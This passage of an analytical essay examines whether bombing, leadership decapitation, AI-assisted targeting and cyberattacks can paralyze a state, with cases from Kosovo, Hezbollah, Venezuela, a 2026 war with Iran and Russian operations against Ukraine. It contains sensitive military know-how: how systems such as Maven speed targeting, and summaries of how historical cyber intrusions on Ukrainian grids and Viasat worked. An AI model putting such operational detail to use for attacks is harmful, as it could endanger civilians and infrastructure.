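Venable and Lukasik (2021), in *'Bombing to Win' at 25*, add that decapitation and denial overlap, because military commanders are part of the armed forces. They also point out that Pape counted bombing as a success only if the enemy surrendered long before complete military defeat. By that rule, the campaign against Germany failed, however much it helped the invading armies. That is a reasonable objection to using the rule to guide commanders, who usually have armies and navies to work with. But Pape's strict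 rule is the right one for judging claims of paralysis.

### Counting the cases

In 2001, the political scientists Michael Horowitz and Dan Reiter tested these ideas statistically on about fifty attempts to coerce a government with air power between 1917 and 1999. Targets gave in more often when their military strategy was vulnerable to air attack, as Pape had argued. The vulnerability of their civilians made no detectable difference. Attackers were less likely to succeed when they demanded a change of leadership, which fits the point about rulers who have nothing to gain from conceding.

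With only fifty cases, even a simple success rate has a margin of error of up to 14 percentage points in either direction, and Horowitz and Reiter were trying to separate the effects of several factors. Such data also tend to leave out governments that gave in to the threat of bombing alone, so the sample leans toward stubborn governments.

The economists Benjamin Jones and Benjamin Olken studied the killing of rulers more directly in 2009. They compared successful assassinations with attempts that narrowly failed, because luck often separates the two. Of 251 serious attempts on national leaders between 1875 and 2004, 59 killed their target. After an autocrat's death, the country was about 13 percentage points more likely to move toward democracy than after a failed attempt. They also found weaker evidence that such killings shorten intense wars but make small conflicts worse. Removing a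 ruler can therefore change a country's course. In most cases it did not, however, and most of these attempts were not foreign air strikes.

### Seventy-eight days over Serbia

The strongest evidence that bombing can coerce a government comes from Kosovo, a province of Serbia with a mostly Albanian population. In March 1999 NATO began bombing to stop Serbian forces from driving Albanians out of the province. Some NATO leaders expected the campaign to take only days. Slobodan Milosevic, who ruled Serbia, held out for 78 days and then withdrew his forces, although NATO had not sent in ground troops.

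Writers disagree about why Milosevic agreed to a deal. Airstrikes on Serbian forces in Kosovo achieved little, because the troops dispersed, hid and used decoys, and the expulsions sped up after the bombing started. Venable and Lukasik note that Milosevic moved toward a deal only after NATO turned to targets deep inside Serbia. Serbs believed that NATO was hitting civilian targets on purpose, which convinced him that it was willing to wreck the whole country. This explanation is closer to punishment than to the denial Pape preferred, though Venable and Lukasik add that diplomatic and economic pressure also played a part.

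CSIS puts more weight on the Serbian public's weariness and on Russia's failure to give Milosevic the support he had hoped for. Others point to the rebels fighting in Kosovo, NATO's growing talk of an invasion, or terms that had become easier to accept because the United Nations would take charge of the province.

In Pape's formula, Russia's refusal lowered Milosevic's chance of holding out, the strikes on Serbia raised the damage he could expect from trying, and the softer terms reduced what he would lose by stopping. Most of this happened within the same few weeks in May and June, so this case alone cannot show which change mattered most. None of the explanations requires paralysis, and the Serbian state was still working when Milosevic gave in.

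On April 22 NATO missiles destroyed Milosevic's official residence while it was empty. Six weeks later he accepted the terms. If the strike had killed him, NATO would have had to wait to see who replaced him and whether the army would obey that person's order to leave Kosovo.

Slobodan Milošević lost power in October 2000, after an election and mass protests. The historian Max Boot argues in *Trump's Iran Attack Was Impressive, but Airpower Has Its Limits* that people under bombing usually rally to their leaders, and that governments such as Serbia's fall only after losing wars in the air and on the ground. CSIS likewise finds little evidence that bombing alone has ever brought down a regime. It warns that a firmly established ruler can gain from surviving an attack, though it thinks a regime already facing revolt might be an exception.

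### Hezbollah and Maduro

Two recent operations went much better. Israel had failed to immobilize Hezbollah from the air in 2006, and in September 2024 it tried again with far better preparation. On September 17 thousands of pagers exploded across Lebanon. Israeli intelligence had hidden explosives in them and sold them to Hezbollah through front companies. Handheld radios exploded the next day. The blasts killed dozens of people, including children, and wounded thousands.

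Within ten days Israeli aircraft had killed the commanders of Hezbollah's elite force and then Hassan Nasrallah, who had led the movement for 32 years. In early October they killed his likely successor. Many Israelis had feared that a full war would bring thousands of rockets a day, but the attacks never reached that scale. In November Hezbollah accepted a ceasefire and dropped its demand that the war in Gaza end first.

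Israel's 2024 campaign against Hezbollah is probably the closest anyone has come to what Warden and Boyd described. Hezbollah lost its leaders, its communications and its trust in its own equipment within two weeks, and it never used most of its strength. But 71 days passed between the first pager explosion and the ceasefire, almost as long as the bombing of Serbia, and Israel sent in ground troops on October 1. Three days before the ceasefire, Hezbollah fired about 250 rockets and other projectiles at Israel.

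Hezbollah, which was large, religious and about forty years old, also survived, as one would have predicted from research on armed groups. Jenna Jordan studied 298 cases in which governments killed or captured leaders of such groups, and found that large, old and religious organizations tend to withstand it. Bryan Price, who studied 207 terrorist groups, was more optimistic about the method, but he too found that its effect fades as a group ages.

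In January 2026 American forces seized Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in Caracas and took him to New York to stand trial. According to the Al Habtoor Research Centre, the operation followed months of surveillance, drew on a source inside his circle, and used more than 150 aircraft from 20 bases. The centre also says AI played a leading role, but its claims about this are not credible. Maduro's vice president, Delcy Rodríguez, took over, most of the government stayed in place, and Washington dealt with her.

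Both attackers knew their target very well. AI might have shortened the months of surveillance by sorting intercepts and images, but Israel still had to become its enemy's supplier, and the Americans still needed a person close to the president. Neither method is easy to repeat, since other groups have heard about the attacks and will now check their pagers.

Both opponents were also much weaker than the attacker. Hezbollah had no air force, and Venezuela could not stop the Americans from flying over its capital. Neither had nuclear weapons, which would have made attacking their command far more dangerous.

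The aims were narrow too. Israel wanted Hezbollah to stop firing and pull back from the border, and the United States wanted one man. By Pape's formula, the surviving leaders had less to lose by giving way than a government asked to surrender its country. In both cases the attackers removed the top of an organization but left enough of it to make a deal. Nasrallah's longtime deputy, Naim Qassem, succeeded him and accepted the ceasefire, and Rodríguez was available to talk to Washington.

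The Stimson Center, an American think tank, believes that the success in Caracas encouraged Washington to attack Iran a few weeks later. American and Israeli forces killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, at the start of that war, but this time President Trump demanded "unconditional surrender" and did not get it.

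## Faster targeting: AI in the 2026 war against Iran

The bombing that killed Khamenei on February 28, 2026, opened the first large war in which American forces relied on AI to find and assign targets. They struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Iran was a favorable test of whether speed alone could paralyze a state, because Israel had already wrecked much of its air defense and it had no nuclear weapons. Yet nine months later, Iran was still attacking American forces in the region and Khamenei's son was in charge, according to O'Connor's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026).

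### From sensor to strike

Drones and satellites produce far more material than people can review. In 2022 an executive at Maxar, a satellite company, said that one analyst would need 85 years to look through a single day of its images. Drew Cukor, a retired Marine colonel, was the first director of Project Maven, which the Pentagon started in 2017 to bring AI to its troops. He recalled that his people used to spend about 97% of their time gathering data and 3% analyzing it.

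CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* recounts both remarks and describes how the Maven Smart System, which the software company Palantir builds, handles the work:

1. Computer-vision models scan drone and satellite images and draw a yellow box around each possible target.
2. The software puts these detections on one map with radar data, intercepted signals and documents. In 2024 the version at Central Command, the American headquarters for the Middle East, drew on 179 sources.
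3. Language models such as Claude look for patterns across thousands of detections. Analysts can ask them what the enemy might be planning, which helps in deciding which targets matter most.
4. An algorithm proposes aircraft or missiles for each target and ranks them. The officer can compare them by distance, fuel and time to strike.
5. After the officer orders the strike, drone and satellite feeds on the same screen show the result.

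People check the labels and give the order. According to the Pentagon's AI chief, Maven replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems (Croxton, 2026, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app*). It had about 20,000 users in May 2025 and more than 100,000 by September 2026 (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). Besides Claude, the war involved Grok, the language model of Elon Musk's company xAI. The US government said in a court case that it had used Grok to enable strikes on Iran (Akram-Boshar, 2026, *Trump Admin Admits to Using Grok to Bomb Iran In Federal Lawsuit*).

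An official at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyzes satellite images for the Pentagon, told the journalist Katrina Manson that computer vision had made targeting ten times faster and that language models made it five times faster again. Together, these gains would make targeting fifty times faster, but the official was anonymous and gave no measurements that outsiders could check.

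The number of strikes has grown much less. The legal scholar Michael Schmitt notes in Just Security's *Strategic Attack on Iran* that the coalition hit a little over 150 targets in the first 24 hours of the 1991 war against Iraq. The 2026 figure is about seven times that, and part of the increase must come from guided weapons, which are now standard. Aircraft and missiles still have to reach the targets, however quickly a staff picks them.

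Maven's object detection is also less reliable than the yellow boxes suggest. In earlier tests it identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for analysts working with the army's 18th Airborne Corps. It did worse outside deserts, which made up most of its training images. The models have improved since then, but a person still has to check their results.

### Where people become the bottleneck

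The 18th Airborne Corps tried out Maven in a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon. Probasco (2024), in *Building the Tech Coalition*, compared the corps's targeting cell with the one that handled urgent targets during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The 2003 cell had more than 2,000 staff, and about 20 people using Maven could match it.

This is the best published measure of how much labor the software saves. But it compares an exercise with a war, and it measures how much work a cell gets through, not how well it chooses targets. The staff in the 2003 Iraq war also worked fast, but all 50 acknowledged strikes on Iraqi leaders missed.

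The same study gave the ultimate goal as 1,000 tactical decisions an hour, according to Army Times' *This system may allow small Army teams to probe 1,000 targets*. The time available for each is:

seconds per decision = 3,600 × people ÷ decisions per hour

With 20 people, each decision gets 72 seconds of one person's attention, or 36 seconds from each person if two have to review it. Better detection shortens this time because the same people have more candidates to judge.

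Hill and Gerras (2026), who teach at the US Army War College, compare these reviewers to Lucy and Ethel in *I Love Lucy*, who fall behind wrapping chocolates on a conveyor belt and start stuffing them into their hats. Hill and Gerras expect some overwhelmed officers to approve recommendations in bundles, some to accept them without scrutiny, and some to change the software's settings without permission so that fewer decisions reach them. An Israeli officer who used Lavender, an AI system that proposed bombing targets in Gaza, admitted to accepting its recommendations without scrutiny. The officer spent about 20 seconds on each target and felt like "a stamp of approval."

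From this Hill and Gerras conclude that human approval will make such systems too slow for high-intensity war, and that weapons able to kill without it are probably inevitable. They support this with reasoning and a few testimonies, but no experiment. They also assume that the enemy sets the pace, as it does for a ship's crew with a drone minutes away. But on February 28 the Americans chose when to attack after weeks of preparation, so any rush in checking the opening targets was at least partly their own choice.

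Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that operators have an "exceedingly small" amount of time to review each target and that mistakes will follow. CSIS says Maven can speed up targeting without losing rigor or judgment. Neither gives figures for how long reviewers spent on the Iranian targets.

### AI in staff exercises

Choosing a target is a narrower job than planning a campaign. In *AI Command and Staff*, Wilcox and Metcalf (2026) describe two exercises at the US Army War College that tested AI on campaign planning.

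In the first exercise, on July 1, 2025, Army strategists in training had to propose an American response to a Chinese cyberattack. They used Donovan, a Scale AI system that ran OpenAI's GPT-4o on a classified network. The students settled on a far less aggressive policy than the model had first recommended. An instructor then noticed that neither the students nor the model had mentioned Taiwan, which any American response to China would affect.

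Wilcox and Metcalf take this as a sign that generative AI's design prevents it from reasoning about anything outside its data. This is doubtful because GPT-4o's training data surely contained a great deal about Taiwan. The students had left Taiwan out of their papers and the scenario did not mention it, so the model was responding to the prompt it was given.

The second exercise, on July 18, was a wargame set in the Pacific for officers on a theater army staff course. The organizers asked one team to begin without Donovan because of what they had seen in earlier experiments. As soon as the rules allowed, the players asked the model for a plan. The plan looked sound but did not account for resource limits. The team noticed the flaw about thirty minutes into play, but one player still defended the plan, saying, "The machine said it was okay." The team nearly lost the game because of the delay.

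Wilcox and Metcalf rightly call their evidence anecdotal, because they report only two events and no scores comparing teams with and without AI. GPT-4o also dates from 2024, and newer models are much better at arithmetic and long plans, two of the weaknesses Wilcox and Metcalf list. The player's deference to the AI is the finding most likely to hold for newer models, since people have less reason to check a machine that is usually right.

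### The war of June 2025

Israel had fought Iran eight months before the 2026 war, and the result encouraged hopes of a quick victory from the air. On June 13, 2025, Israeli aircraft began attacking nuclear sites, air defenses and missile forces, and killed several of Iran's top commanders on the first night. The United States also bombed three nuclear sites during the war, which lasted twelve days. President Trump said the American strikes had "obliterated" Iran's nuclear capability.

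Schmitt thinks airpower worked fairly well in June because its objective was limited, but the result did not last. Iran reportedly kept highly enriched uranium in an underground store that the bombs had not damaged, and it barred international inspectors from the bombed sites. Within a year, the Trump administration was citing the nuclear program as a reason to attack again. During the June fighting, Iran also replaced its dead commanders quickly and kept firing missiles until the ceasefire.

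The two sides could stop fighting in June partly because neither had to concede much. In 2026 the attackers wanted far more. American and Israeli leaders hinted at regime change, and Trump demanded unconditional surrender. In Pape's formula, these demands raise the value of what the Iranian government is defending, because it stands to lose nearly everything it has.

### Thirty-eight days of bombing

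On February 28 American and Israeli forces struck Iran's leaders, command posts, air defenses, missile forces and navy at nearly the same time. This was much like the parallel attack Warden had described. Schmitt judges that the opening unfolded inside Iran's OODA loop, meaning events moved faster than its leaders could follow.

The Revolutionary Guards, the force that protects the regime, still fired missiles and drones at Israel and at American bases on the day the supreme leader was killed. Iran had organized its defense so that regional commanders could fight on without orders from Tehran.

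Xinhua's *Timeline* (2026), a chronology by the Chinese state news agency, gives the dates that followed. On March 3 a Guards commander claimed full control of the Strait of Hormuz, the passage through which much of the world's oil leaves the Persian Gulf. On March 8 the Assembly of Experts, the clerical body that appoints the supreme leader, chose Khamenei's son Mojtaba. Four days later, in his first public remarks, he called for keeping the strait closed. Iran had begun the closure, its most effective countermove, during the eight days it had no supreme leader.

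Schmitt says the succession was quick because Iran spreads authority across institutions, above all the Guards. He considers the son at least as hard-line as the father. He also thinks that killing Khamenei on the first night used up the attackers' greatest leverage before bargaining began and convinced the regime it was fighting for survival.

American forces struck more than 13,000 targets in 38 days, according to The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran*. They struck about 1,000 on the first day and averaged some 320 a day after that. Munitions, aircraft and crews limit how long any force can keep up the opening pace. Schmitt's main criticism is that nobody was ready to exploit the confusion of the first days. In 2003 American ground troops advanced on Baghdad while bombs fell on the Iraqi command, but in 2026 there was no such force and the advantage quickly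 faded.

When the United States had struck 10,000 targets, Admiral Cooper announced that it had destroyed 92% of the Iranian navy's largest vessels and that Iran could no longer project naval power in any meaningful way, The Jerusalem Post reported. Iran closed the Strait of Hormuz without those ships. On March 21 Trump threatened to bomb Iran's energy system unless it reopened the strait within 48 hours, then twice postponed the attack. Iran rejected a 15-point American peace plan on April 6, and two days later both sides agreed to a two-week ceasefire.

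### Pauses and resumptions

| Dates in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| February 28 to April 7 | American and Israeli bombing; Iran closes the strait |
| April 8 to July 7 | Ceasefire with several violations; American naval blockade from April 13; in mid-June the two sides sign a memorandum that starts 60 days of talks |
| July 8 to July 24 | Renewed American strikes, mostly around the strait |
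| July 25 to August 29 | Pause in the strikes; the 60 days run out without an agreement; new American sanctions |
| August 30 to early December | Occasional American strikes, a blockade of Iranian ports and escorts for merchant ships |

The July fighting began when the United States struck 80 targets after attacks on commercial ships. The Guards responded by attacking what they said were 85 American military sites in Bahrain and Kuwait. On July 12 Iran declared the strait closed and hit a Cypriot-flagged merchant ship, and the United States struck again (Raufoglu, *US Launches Fresh Strikes On Iran After Tehran Closes Strait Of Hormuz*). By July 17, American forces had finished a seventh consecutive night of strikes on surveillance sites, underground weapons stores and other targets, according to CENTCOM (2026).

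A week later Trump stopped the bombing. Axios' *Top U.S. military commander in Middle East advised halting Hormuz bombing* (2026) reported that Cooper had told Washington that the strikes had greatly weakened Iran's ability to attack ships and that the designated targets "had been mostly exhausted." Ynetnews, summarizing the story, wrote that the bombing had reached the limit of its effectiveness.

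O'Connor presents this as the United States running out of targets in Iran, but the original story seems to have meant only the list of targets for the strait. A longer quotation by the military blogger cdrsalamander, in *Squinting at the Iran Decision Brief*, shows that Cooper also mentioned a return to major combat operations to finish the remaining 20% of designated targets. Software that proposes targets in seconds could not keep the strait list full for more than about two weeks, presumably because it can find only targets that exist and are worth bombing.

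The latest stage of the war has been slower. On August 30 the United States struck near the Strait of Hormuz for the first time in a month, after an American official said the Guards were preparing to launch rockets carrying sea mines, according to The National's *US strikes Iran near Strait of Hormuz in first military action* (2026). The United States struck there again in early November, according to Arab News' *US strikes in the Strait of Hormuz create more questions* (2026). By then the Pentagon put the war's cost at $48.3 billion.

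On December 4 Iran's top security official said that the country's seven conditions for reopening the strait were not negotiable. Trump said that the blockade was choking Iran's economy and that he needed neither more bombing nor a deal, but he also said it would "make sense" for Israel to resume its strikes. CBS News' *Iran doubles down on demands to end war* also cites Central Command as saying that American forces had destroyed two mine-laying sea drones in a week.

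The extent of the strait's closure is disputed. O'Connor wrote in late November that a few oil tankers were braving an effective blockade. Central Command says that in recent months it has guided more than 4,000 commercial vessels out of the Gulf, carrying two billion barrels of crude oil. That is about a hundred days of traffic at the prewar rate of roughly 20 million barrels a day. Attacks on tankers continue, and the escorts are expensive. Iran can evidently no longer prevent ships from passing, but it can still make the trip dangerous.

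### The launchers that survived

In May the *Washington Post* reported a confidential CIA assessment that Iran still had about 75% of its prewar mobile launchers and 70% of its missiles. According to the assessment, Iran had also reopened nearly all its underground missile stores, repaired damaged missiles and finished assembling new ones. The *New York Times* reported that Iran could again use 30 of its 33 missile sites along the strait. Trump had said that only 18 or 19% of Iran's missile capability was left.

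Cooper rejected the estimates when a senator asked about them. "The numbers I've seen in open source are not accurate," he said, according to Northwestern University's Medill journalism school. He gave no numbers for launchers or missiles but said that American strikes had cut Iran's defense industry by 90%. Air Force Times' *Iran military threat is diminished but not eliminated, CENTCOM chief says* (2026) reported that he acknowledged at the same hearing that Iran kept "a very moderate, if not small, capability" to strike its neighbors. An intelligence agency has less reason than a campaign's commander to make the campaign look successful, but outsiders have seen only press accounts of the agency's assessment. Iran's attacks in June and July show that it kept a substantial force, whatever the exact share.

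The pseudonymous historian Secretary of Defense Rock finds the same pattern in the Second World War in *Square Peg in a Round Hole* (2026). In late 1943 Allied photographs revealed 96 large launching sites for German V-1 flying bombs in northern France. Bombers struck them so thoroughly that the Germans used no more than two. The Germans then switched to small, camouflaged sites made largely of prefabricated parts. In the summer of 1944, thousands of Allied flights failed to stop them from launching more than 80 flying bombs a day. The launches ended when Allied troops overran the sites.

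AI should matter most against mobile launchers, because a launcher may be in the open for only minutes and a faster staff has a better chance of catching it. If the leaked figure is right, Iran lost a quarter of its launchers and was not crippled. Destroying a quarter would still be a large improvement on 1991, when investigators could not confirm that aircraft had destroyed a single mobile Scud launcher in Iraq.

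By late May the easy targets were gone. According to EurAsian Times' *U.S. Draws Up New Iran "Hit List"* (2026), the targets left on the American list were mostly underground sites and scattered mobile launchers.

### The school in Minab

On the first day of the war, a strike hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh girls' elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran, and killed 156 civilians, 120 of them children. American officials have confirmed to several news outlets that the United States was involved. Press reports blamed outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. The Pentagon has not released its own findings, so how much the software contributed is still unknown.

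An old database entry could have misled a staff without AI just as easily. In 1988 the crew of the USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people, and investigators blamed errors by overwhelmed sailors. Larry Lewis, who advised the State and Defense Departments on preventing civilian deaths, told O'Connor that such deaths often come from "false assumptions that go unchallenged." AI that copies existing procedures can repeat those errors faster.

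The number of errors depends on pace as well as accuracy. A force that strikes 150 targets a day and gets 3% of them wrong makes four or five mistakes a day. A force that strikes 1,000 a day and gets 1% wrong makes ten. If the number of strikes doubles, the error rate has to halve to keep mistakes from rising.

### Why the bombing did not settle the war

William Owen, the editor of Military Strategy Magazine, thinks most criticism of the campaign rests on very thin evidence. In the magazine's May 2026 *Editorial*, he argued that airpower can certainly wreck a country's oil industry, power supply and transport, but that politics held it back. He called it negligent to base a campaign on the hope that bombing would set off a national uprising. On this view, governments limited what the air forces could do and made bad choices.

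Trump's postponed attack on Iran's energy system fits Owen's account, because Warden's model of rings places energy just outside the leadership. An advocate of paralysis could say that the Americans left out part of the strategy. But Saddam did not give in after the coalition blacked out most of Iraq in 1991, which is a reason to doubt that attacking Iran's energy system would have worked. Owen was also writing in May, during a ceasefire, and his complaint about hasty verdicts is weaker now that the war has gone on for seven more months without a settlement.

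In *Iran was the most successful failure in US airpower history* (Breaking Defense, 2026), Maximilian Bremer, a retired Air Force colonel, and Kelly Grieco, a security scholar, argue that the United States won a war of destruction above 20,000 feet but lost a war of disruption near the surface around the Strait of Hormuz. Iran's main weapon there was the Shahed, a slow drone that costs tens of thousands of dollars. Drones and missiles made the passage so dangerous that insurance for it practically collapsed and hundreds of ships were stuck in the Gulf. The same threat pushed American carriers, stealth fighters and refueling planes farther away. From there they could bomb Tehran but could not watch over the 21-mile-wide strait, where a drone can reach an oil tanker within minutes.

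Iran did not need to win many of these encounters. Bremer and Grieco think people tolerate sudden devastation better than growing inconvenience. Iran was fighting for its existence, while Americans were watching gasoline prices. When the United States responded with a blockade, US intelligence agencies expected Iran to hold out for at least 90 to 120 days.

Schmitt agrees about the strait but doubts that airpower could have achieved the American aims. No air force can choose a dead ruler's successor, hold a coastline or count uranium in a tunnel. The aims also kept changing, from destroying Iran's missiles and navy to regime change and then to reopening the strait, which had been open when the war began. Schmitt thinks Iran needs only a believable threat to keep ships away, so destroying most of its weapons may achieve little.

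The crux between them is whether better weapons for the strait would have been enough. Bremer and Grieco want the Pentagon to buy long-loitering drones, mobile air defenses and cheap interceptors, which makes sense only if presence can defeat the threat. A rough calculation suggests that the size of the threat does matter. Take a supertanker carrying two million barrels, with ship and cargo together worth $300 million:

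- If it has a 10% chance of being lost, the expected loss is $30 million, or $15 a barrel.
- If the chance is 1%, the expected loss is $3 million, or $1.50 a barrel, which buyers in a shortage would gladly pay.

The numbers are invented, and crews may refuse to sail at odds that an insurer would accept. Still, the escorts of recent months support the same conclusion, since thousands of ships have left the Gulf while Iran's threat remained believable. This supports Bremer and Grieco's view of how to reopen a strait. Schmitt's argument is stronger on the war as a whole, because escorting tankers does not make Iran accept American terms.

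### What the war shows about AI

*The Latest Chapter In American Military Muddling* concludes that strategic airpower failed again in the war, even with AI's help (Arquilla, 2026). That is a fair judgment of airpower, but AI's effect is harder to judge because nobody fought the same war without it.

Several of the decisions that shaped the outcome had little to do with software. Political leaders chose to kill Khamenei first and to attack without a ground force. According to Schmitt, American military leaders had foreseen that Iran might close the strait, but the politicians rejected the idea. Srivatsan, the retired Indian naval commander, hypothesized that AI planning tools had buried the warning. Schmitt's account weakens that hypothesis, because at least some version of the warning reached the people in charge.

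AI probably made the least difference on the first day, the source of the most famous number. The Americans had weeks to prepare the opening target list, and a large staff with older tools could have drawn up much of it. Faster targeting should help more with targets that move or appear during the fighting. AI also helped protect American crews. Lieutenant General Michael Conley, head of Air Force Special Operations Command, said it had cut the time for getting threat warnings to the cockpit from 20 or 30 minutes to two or three seconds.

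Speed can also bring a campaign to its limit sooner. A list of 13,000 targets would last 87 days at the 1991 opening rate of 150 a day, but only 13 days at 1,000 a day. The faster attacker gains only if the enemy gives in before the list runs out, or if someone uses the enemy's confusion to achieve something lasting. Otherwise the attacker just reaches the hard targets earlier. Feldstein told O'Connor that leaders had "conflated speed/scale with military victory" and were surprised when the war did not go as they expected.

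One war is enough to refute the claim that a country can paralyze a rival state just by deciding faster. Iran was by far the weaker side, and it still retaliated on the first day. The war is much weaker evidence against the other claims for AI, because nobody had superintelligence or weapons developed through a long lead in AI, and Iran's position on the Strait of Hormuz gave it leverage that few countries have.

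Measuring AI's contribution would require records that Central Command presumably has, such as who or what first proposed each target, how long people spent checking it and what the bomb hit. An analyst could use them to compare targets the software proposed with targets people found. Lewis warns that militaries cannot tell whether their AI tools are helping unless they assess the effects of operations that use them.

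The closest thing to a public comparison is from Somalia, where the United States tested early versions of Maven. In *Maven's dawn*, Shabibi (2026) found that civilian harm rose after the United States began using AI for targeting there, and found no evidence that the technology had reduced it. A before-and-after comparison cannot separate the software's effect from the effects of other changes in the war, such as where the fighting moved or how many strikes commanders ordered.

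## Disabling a country by cyberattack

In the war against Iran, American software could propose targets much faster than aircraft could reach them. A cyberattack avoids that delay because its commands cross the world in less than a second, and the same command can go to thousands of machines. This speed and scale are the appeal of the weapon Hendrycks and colleagues imagine, which would destroy a country's infrastructure in one attack.

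In *The Subversive Trilemma* (2021), Lennart Maschmeyer compares the expectation that cyberattacks could disable a country with Douhet's claims for the bomber. He notes that by 1945 nobody doubted that bombers could destroy their targets, and people argued only about whether the destruction brought political results. Hackers have never shown that they can destroy on that scale, so it remains open whether cyberattacks can do so and whether the damage would bring political results.

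### Four requirements that conflict

To disable a whole country, attackers would need access to many different systems, because hundreds of companies run its power, water, telephones and banks on different equipment. These systems would have to fail together, or those still working could help the rest, and they would have to stay down despite repair efforts. The attackers would also have to stay hidden until the attack, since a victim who finds them can cancel stolen passwords, remove the malicious software and patch the flaw that let them in.

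Secrecy conflicts with the other three. Suppose that defenders have a chance *q* each month of discovering any one intrusion. If the discoveries are independent, the chance that attackers who hold *n* systems for *m* months stay hidden in all of them is:

chance of staying hidden = (1 − *q*)^(*n* × *m*)

With an invented *q* of 0.1%, the results are:

| Systems held | Months held | Chance that nobody notices |
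|---|---|---|
| 10 | 12 | 89% |
| 100 | 12 | 30% |
| 1,000 | 12 | less than 0.001% |
| 100 | 1 | 90% |
| 1,000 | 1 | 37% |

One discovery need not ruin the whole operation if the attackers use different tools in each place, but making those tools takes time. As the last two rows show, attackers who could do a year's preparation in a month would have a fair chance of hiding in many more places.

### Speed, intensity and control

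Maschmeyer treats hacking as a form of subversion. Like a spy inside a ministry, a hacker turns the victim's own system against it and usually fails if discovered. Maschmeyer measures such operations by their speed, intensity and control. Speed depends on how long an operation takes from the start of the work to its effect. Intensity combines how badly each target suffers with how many targets there are. Control covers both the attackers' hold on the system and their ability to cause the effect they want without causing others.

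Maschmeyer argues that attackers who gain speed, intensity or precision usually lose some of the others. Hackers who work quickly study the system less, so they make more mistakes and are easier to detect. Hackers who want more intense effects need deeper access in more places. Hackers who want precise effects must study and test for longer and usually settle for fewer targets. Stuxnet, the malicious software that sabotaged Iranian uranium centrifuges, took five years to develop. Even so, it spread far beyond its target, and an antivirus firm in Belarus discovered it.

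He tested the argument on five operations against Ukraine between 2014 and 2017, which he attributes to groups working for Russia. Sandworm, a group in Russian military intelligence, carried out the last four.

| Operation | Preparation | Effect | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Election commission, 2014 | 2 to 3 months | Disabled the commission's computers | Staff restored them from backups before election day |
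| Power grid, 2015 | 19 months | 230,000 people lost power | Power back within 6 hours |
| Power grid, 2016 | 31 months | One substation near Kyiv shut down | Power back after 75 minutes |
| NotPetya, 2017 | 6 months | Destroyed data on about 500,000 computers in Ukraine | Spread to 65 countries, including Russia |
| BadRabbit, 2017 | 12 months | Locked computers at about 200 targets | Victims could recover their data |

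### Two power cuts

The 2015 operation began in May 2014 with emails to employees of Ukrainian energy companies, sent from a Portuguese university's server. Somebody opened the attachment, which was about Ukraine's railways. The hackers needed five more months to reach the systems that control electrical equipment and another fourteen to learn how to operate them. On December 23, 2015, they disconnected about 30 substations and flooded the companies' telephone lines with calls. Ninety minutes later they erased the data on the companies' computers to delay repairs.

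The crews switched to manual control and restored power within six hours. The blackout affected less than 1% of Ukrainians. The hackers had also been lucky, because the companies had noticed the intrusion months earlier and done nothing about it.

For the second attack, Sandworm built more advanced software that could in theory have disabled safety devices and damaged the machinery. The hackers missed that the equipment read network addresses in reverse order, so it could not interpret many of their commands. The grid company had learned from the first attack and switched to manual control faster.

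In the repair model, hackers facing six-hour repairs would have had to cut the power again after every two hours of service to keep it off 75% of the time. Their next attack on the grid came almost a year after the first, in a different city.

### The attack that got out of control

NotPetya came closest to a nationwide effect. Sandworm broke into the company that made a popular Ukrainian accounting program and hid NotPetya in an update, which customers' computers installed automatically. The malicious software then spread by itself and made the data on each machine unrecoverable. Maschmeyer puts the cost at about 0.5% of Ukraine's output for 2017, or roughly what the country produces in two days.

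The hackers achieved speed and scale by giving up control of the software, which spread to the Russian state oil company Rosneft. The United States later imposed sanctions and charged six Russian officers. Ukraine did not change its pro-European policy. The hackers deliberately limited the spread of BadRabbit, and its effect was too small to matter.

These cases fit the theory well, but there are only five, all against one country. Maschmeyer also rates the 2016 attack as more intense than the 2015 one because of what the software could have done, although it did less. Counting potential effects as intensity makes the theory harder to refute. Russia may also have been only testing its tools, though Maschmeyer doubts this because using a tool shows future victims how to block it.

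Others dispute how widely these limits apply. Healey (2022) objected that Maschmeyer had ignored several key factors in concluding that cyber operations have limited use. In his reply, Maschmeyer (2022) argued that cyber operations become less effective as the attacker's goal becomes more important and urgent. That narrower claim still casts doubt on paralysis, which is a highly important and urgent goal. According to War on the Rocks, however, US Cyber Command spends weeks or months on operations that could take hours because it inherited the patient habits of an intelligence agency. If so, a reorganized force could be much faster without new technology.

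### The first weeks of the 2022 invasion

On February 24, 2022, about an hour before Russian troops crossed the border, Russian military hackers attacked a satellite internet network that Ukraine's army and police were known to use. According to *KA-SAT Network cyber attack overview* (2022), published by the network's American owner, Viasat, the attackers got in through a badly configured remote-access device, reached the part of the network that managed customers' modems, and sent commands that overwrote the modems' memory.

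Several thousand customers in Ukraine and tens of thousands elsewhere in Europe lost their connection. Viasat stabilized the network largely within hours and fully within days, but many customers had to wait for a new modem. By the end of March, the company had shipped nearly 30,000 modems.

The military effect is still unclear. Victor Zhora, a senior Ukrainian cybersecurity official, first spoke of "a really huge loss in communications," then said the satellite link was only a backup for the army. Ukrainian commanders around Kyiv lost contact with their troops, but they blamed radio jamming. Bateman (2022), in *Russia's Wartime Cyber Operations in Ukraine*, considers it plausible that the satellite disruption and the jamming together gave Russia an advantage in the first battles.

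Russia also attacked 22 Ukrainian organizations with data-destroying software in the first week, according to Microsoft's count. The rate fell to about three attacks a week over the next five weeks, and to one a week by mid-April. In late March an attack on Ukraine's largest landline operator, together with the company's own countermeasures, cut its connectivity by 85%, but service was mostly back the next day. On April 8 hackers tried to cut power to as many as two million people, but defenders stopped them. By contrast, President Zelenskyy said in November that physical attacks on the power system had left 4.5 million people without electricity.

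Bateman concluded that physical weapons had done several orders of magnitude more damage than cyberattacks had against almost every kind of target. He wrote less than a year into the war and relied partly on Ukrainian officials and security companies, who had reasons to stress successful defense. He gave several explanations for the difference, including Ukraine's preparations, foreign help and Russia's poor planning. The most relevant to AI is Russia's limited capacity. Russia could apparently sustain the necessary pace of attacks for only a few weeks, because its hackers used up their prepared tools and turned to cruder methods. AI that could write new tools and run many operations at once might remove that limit.

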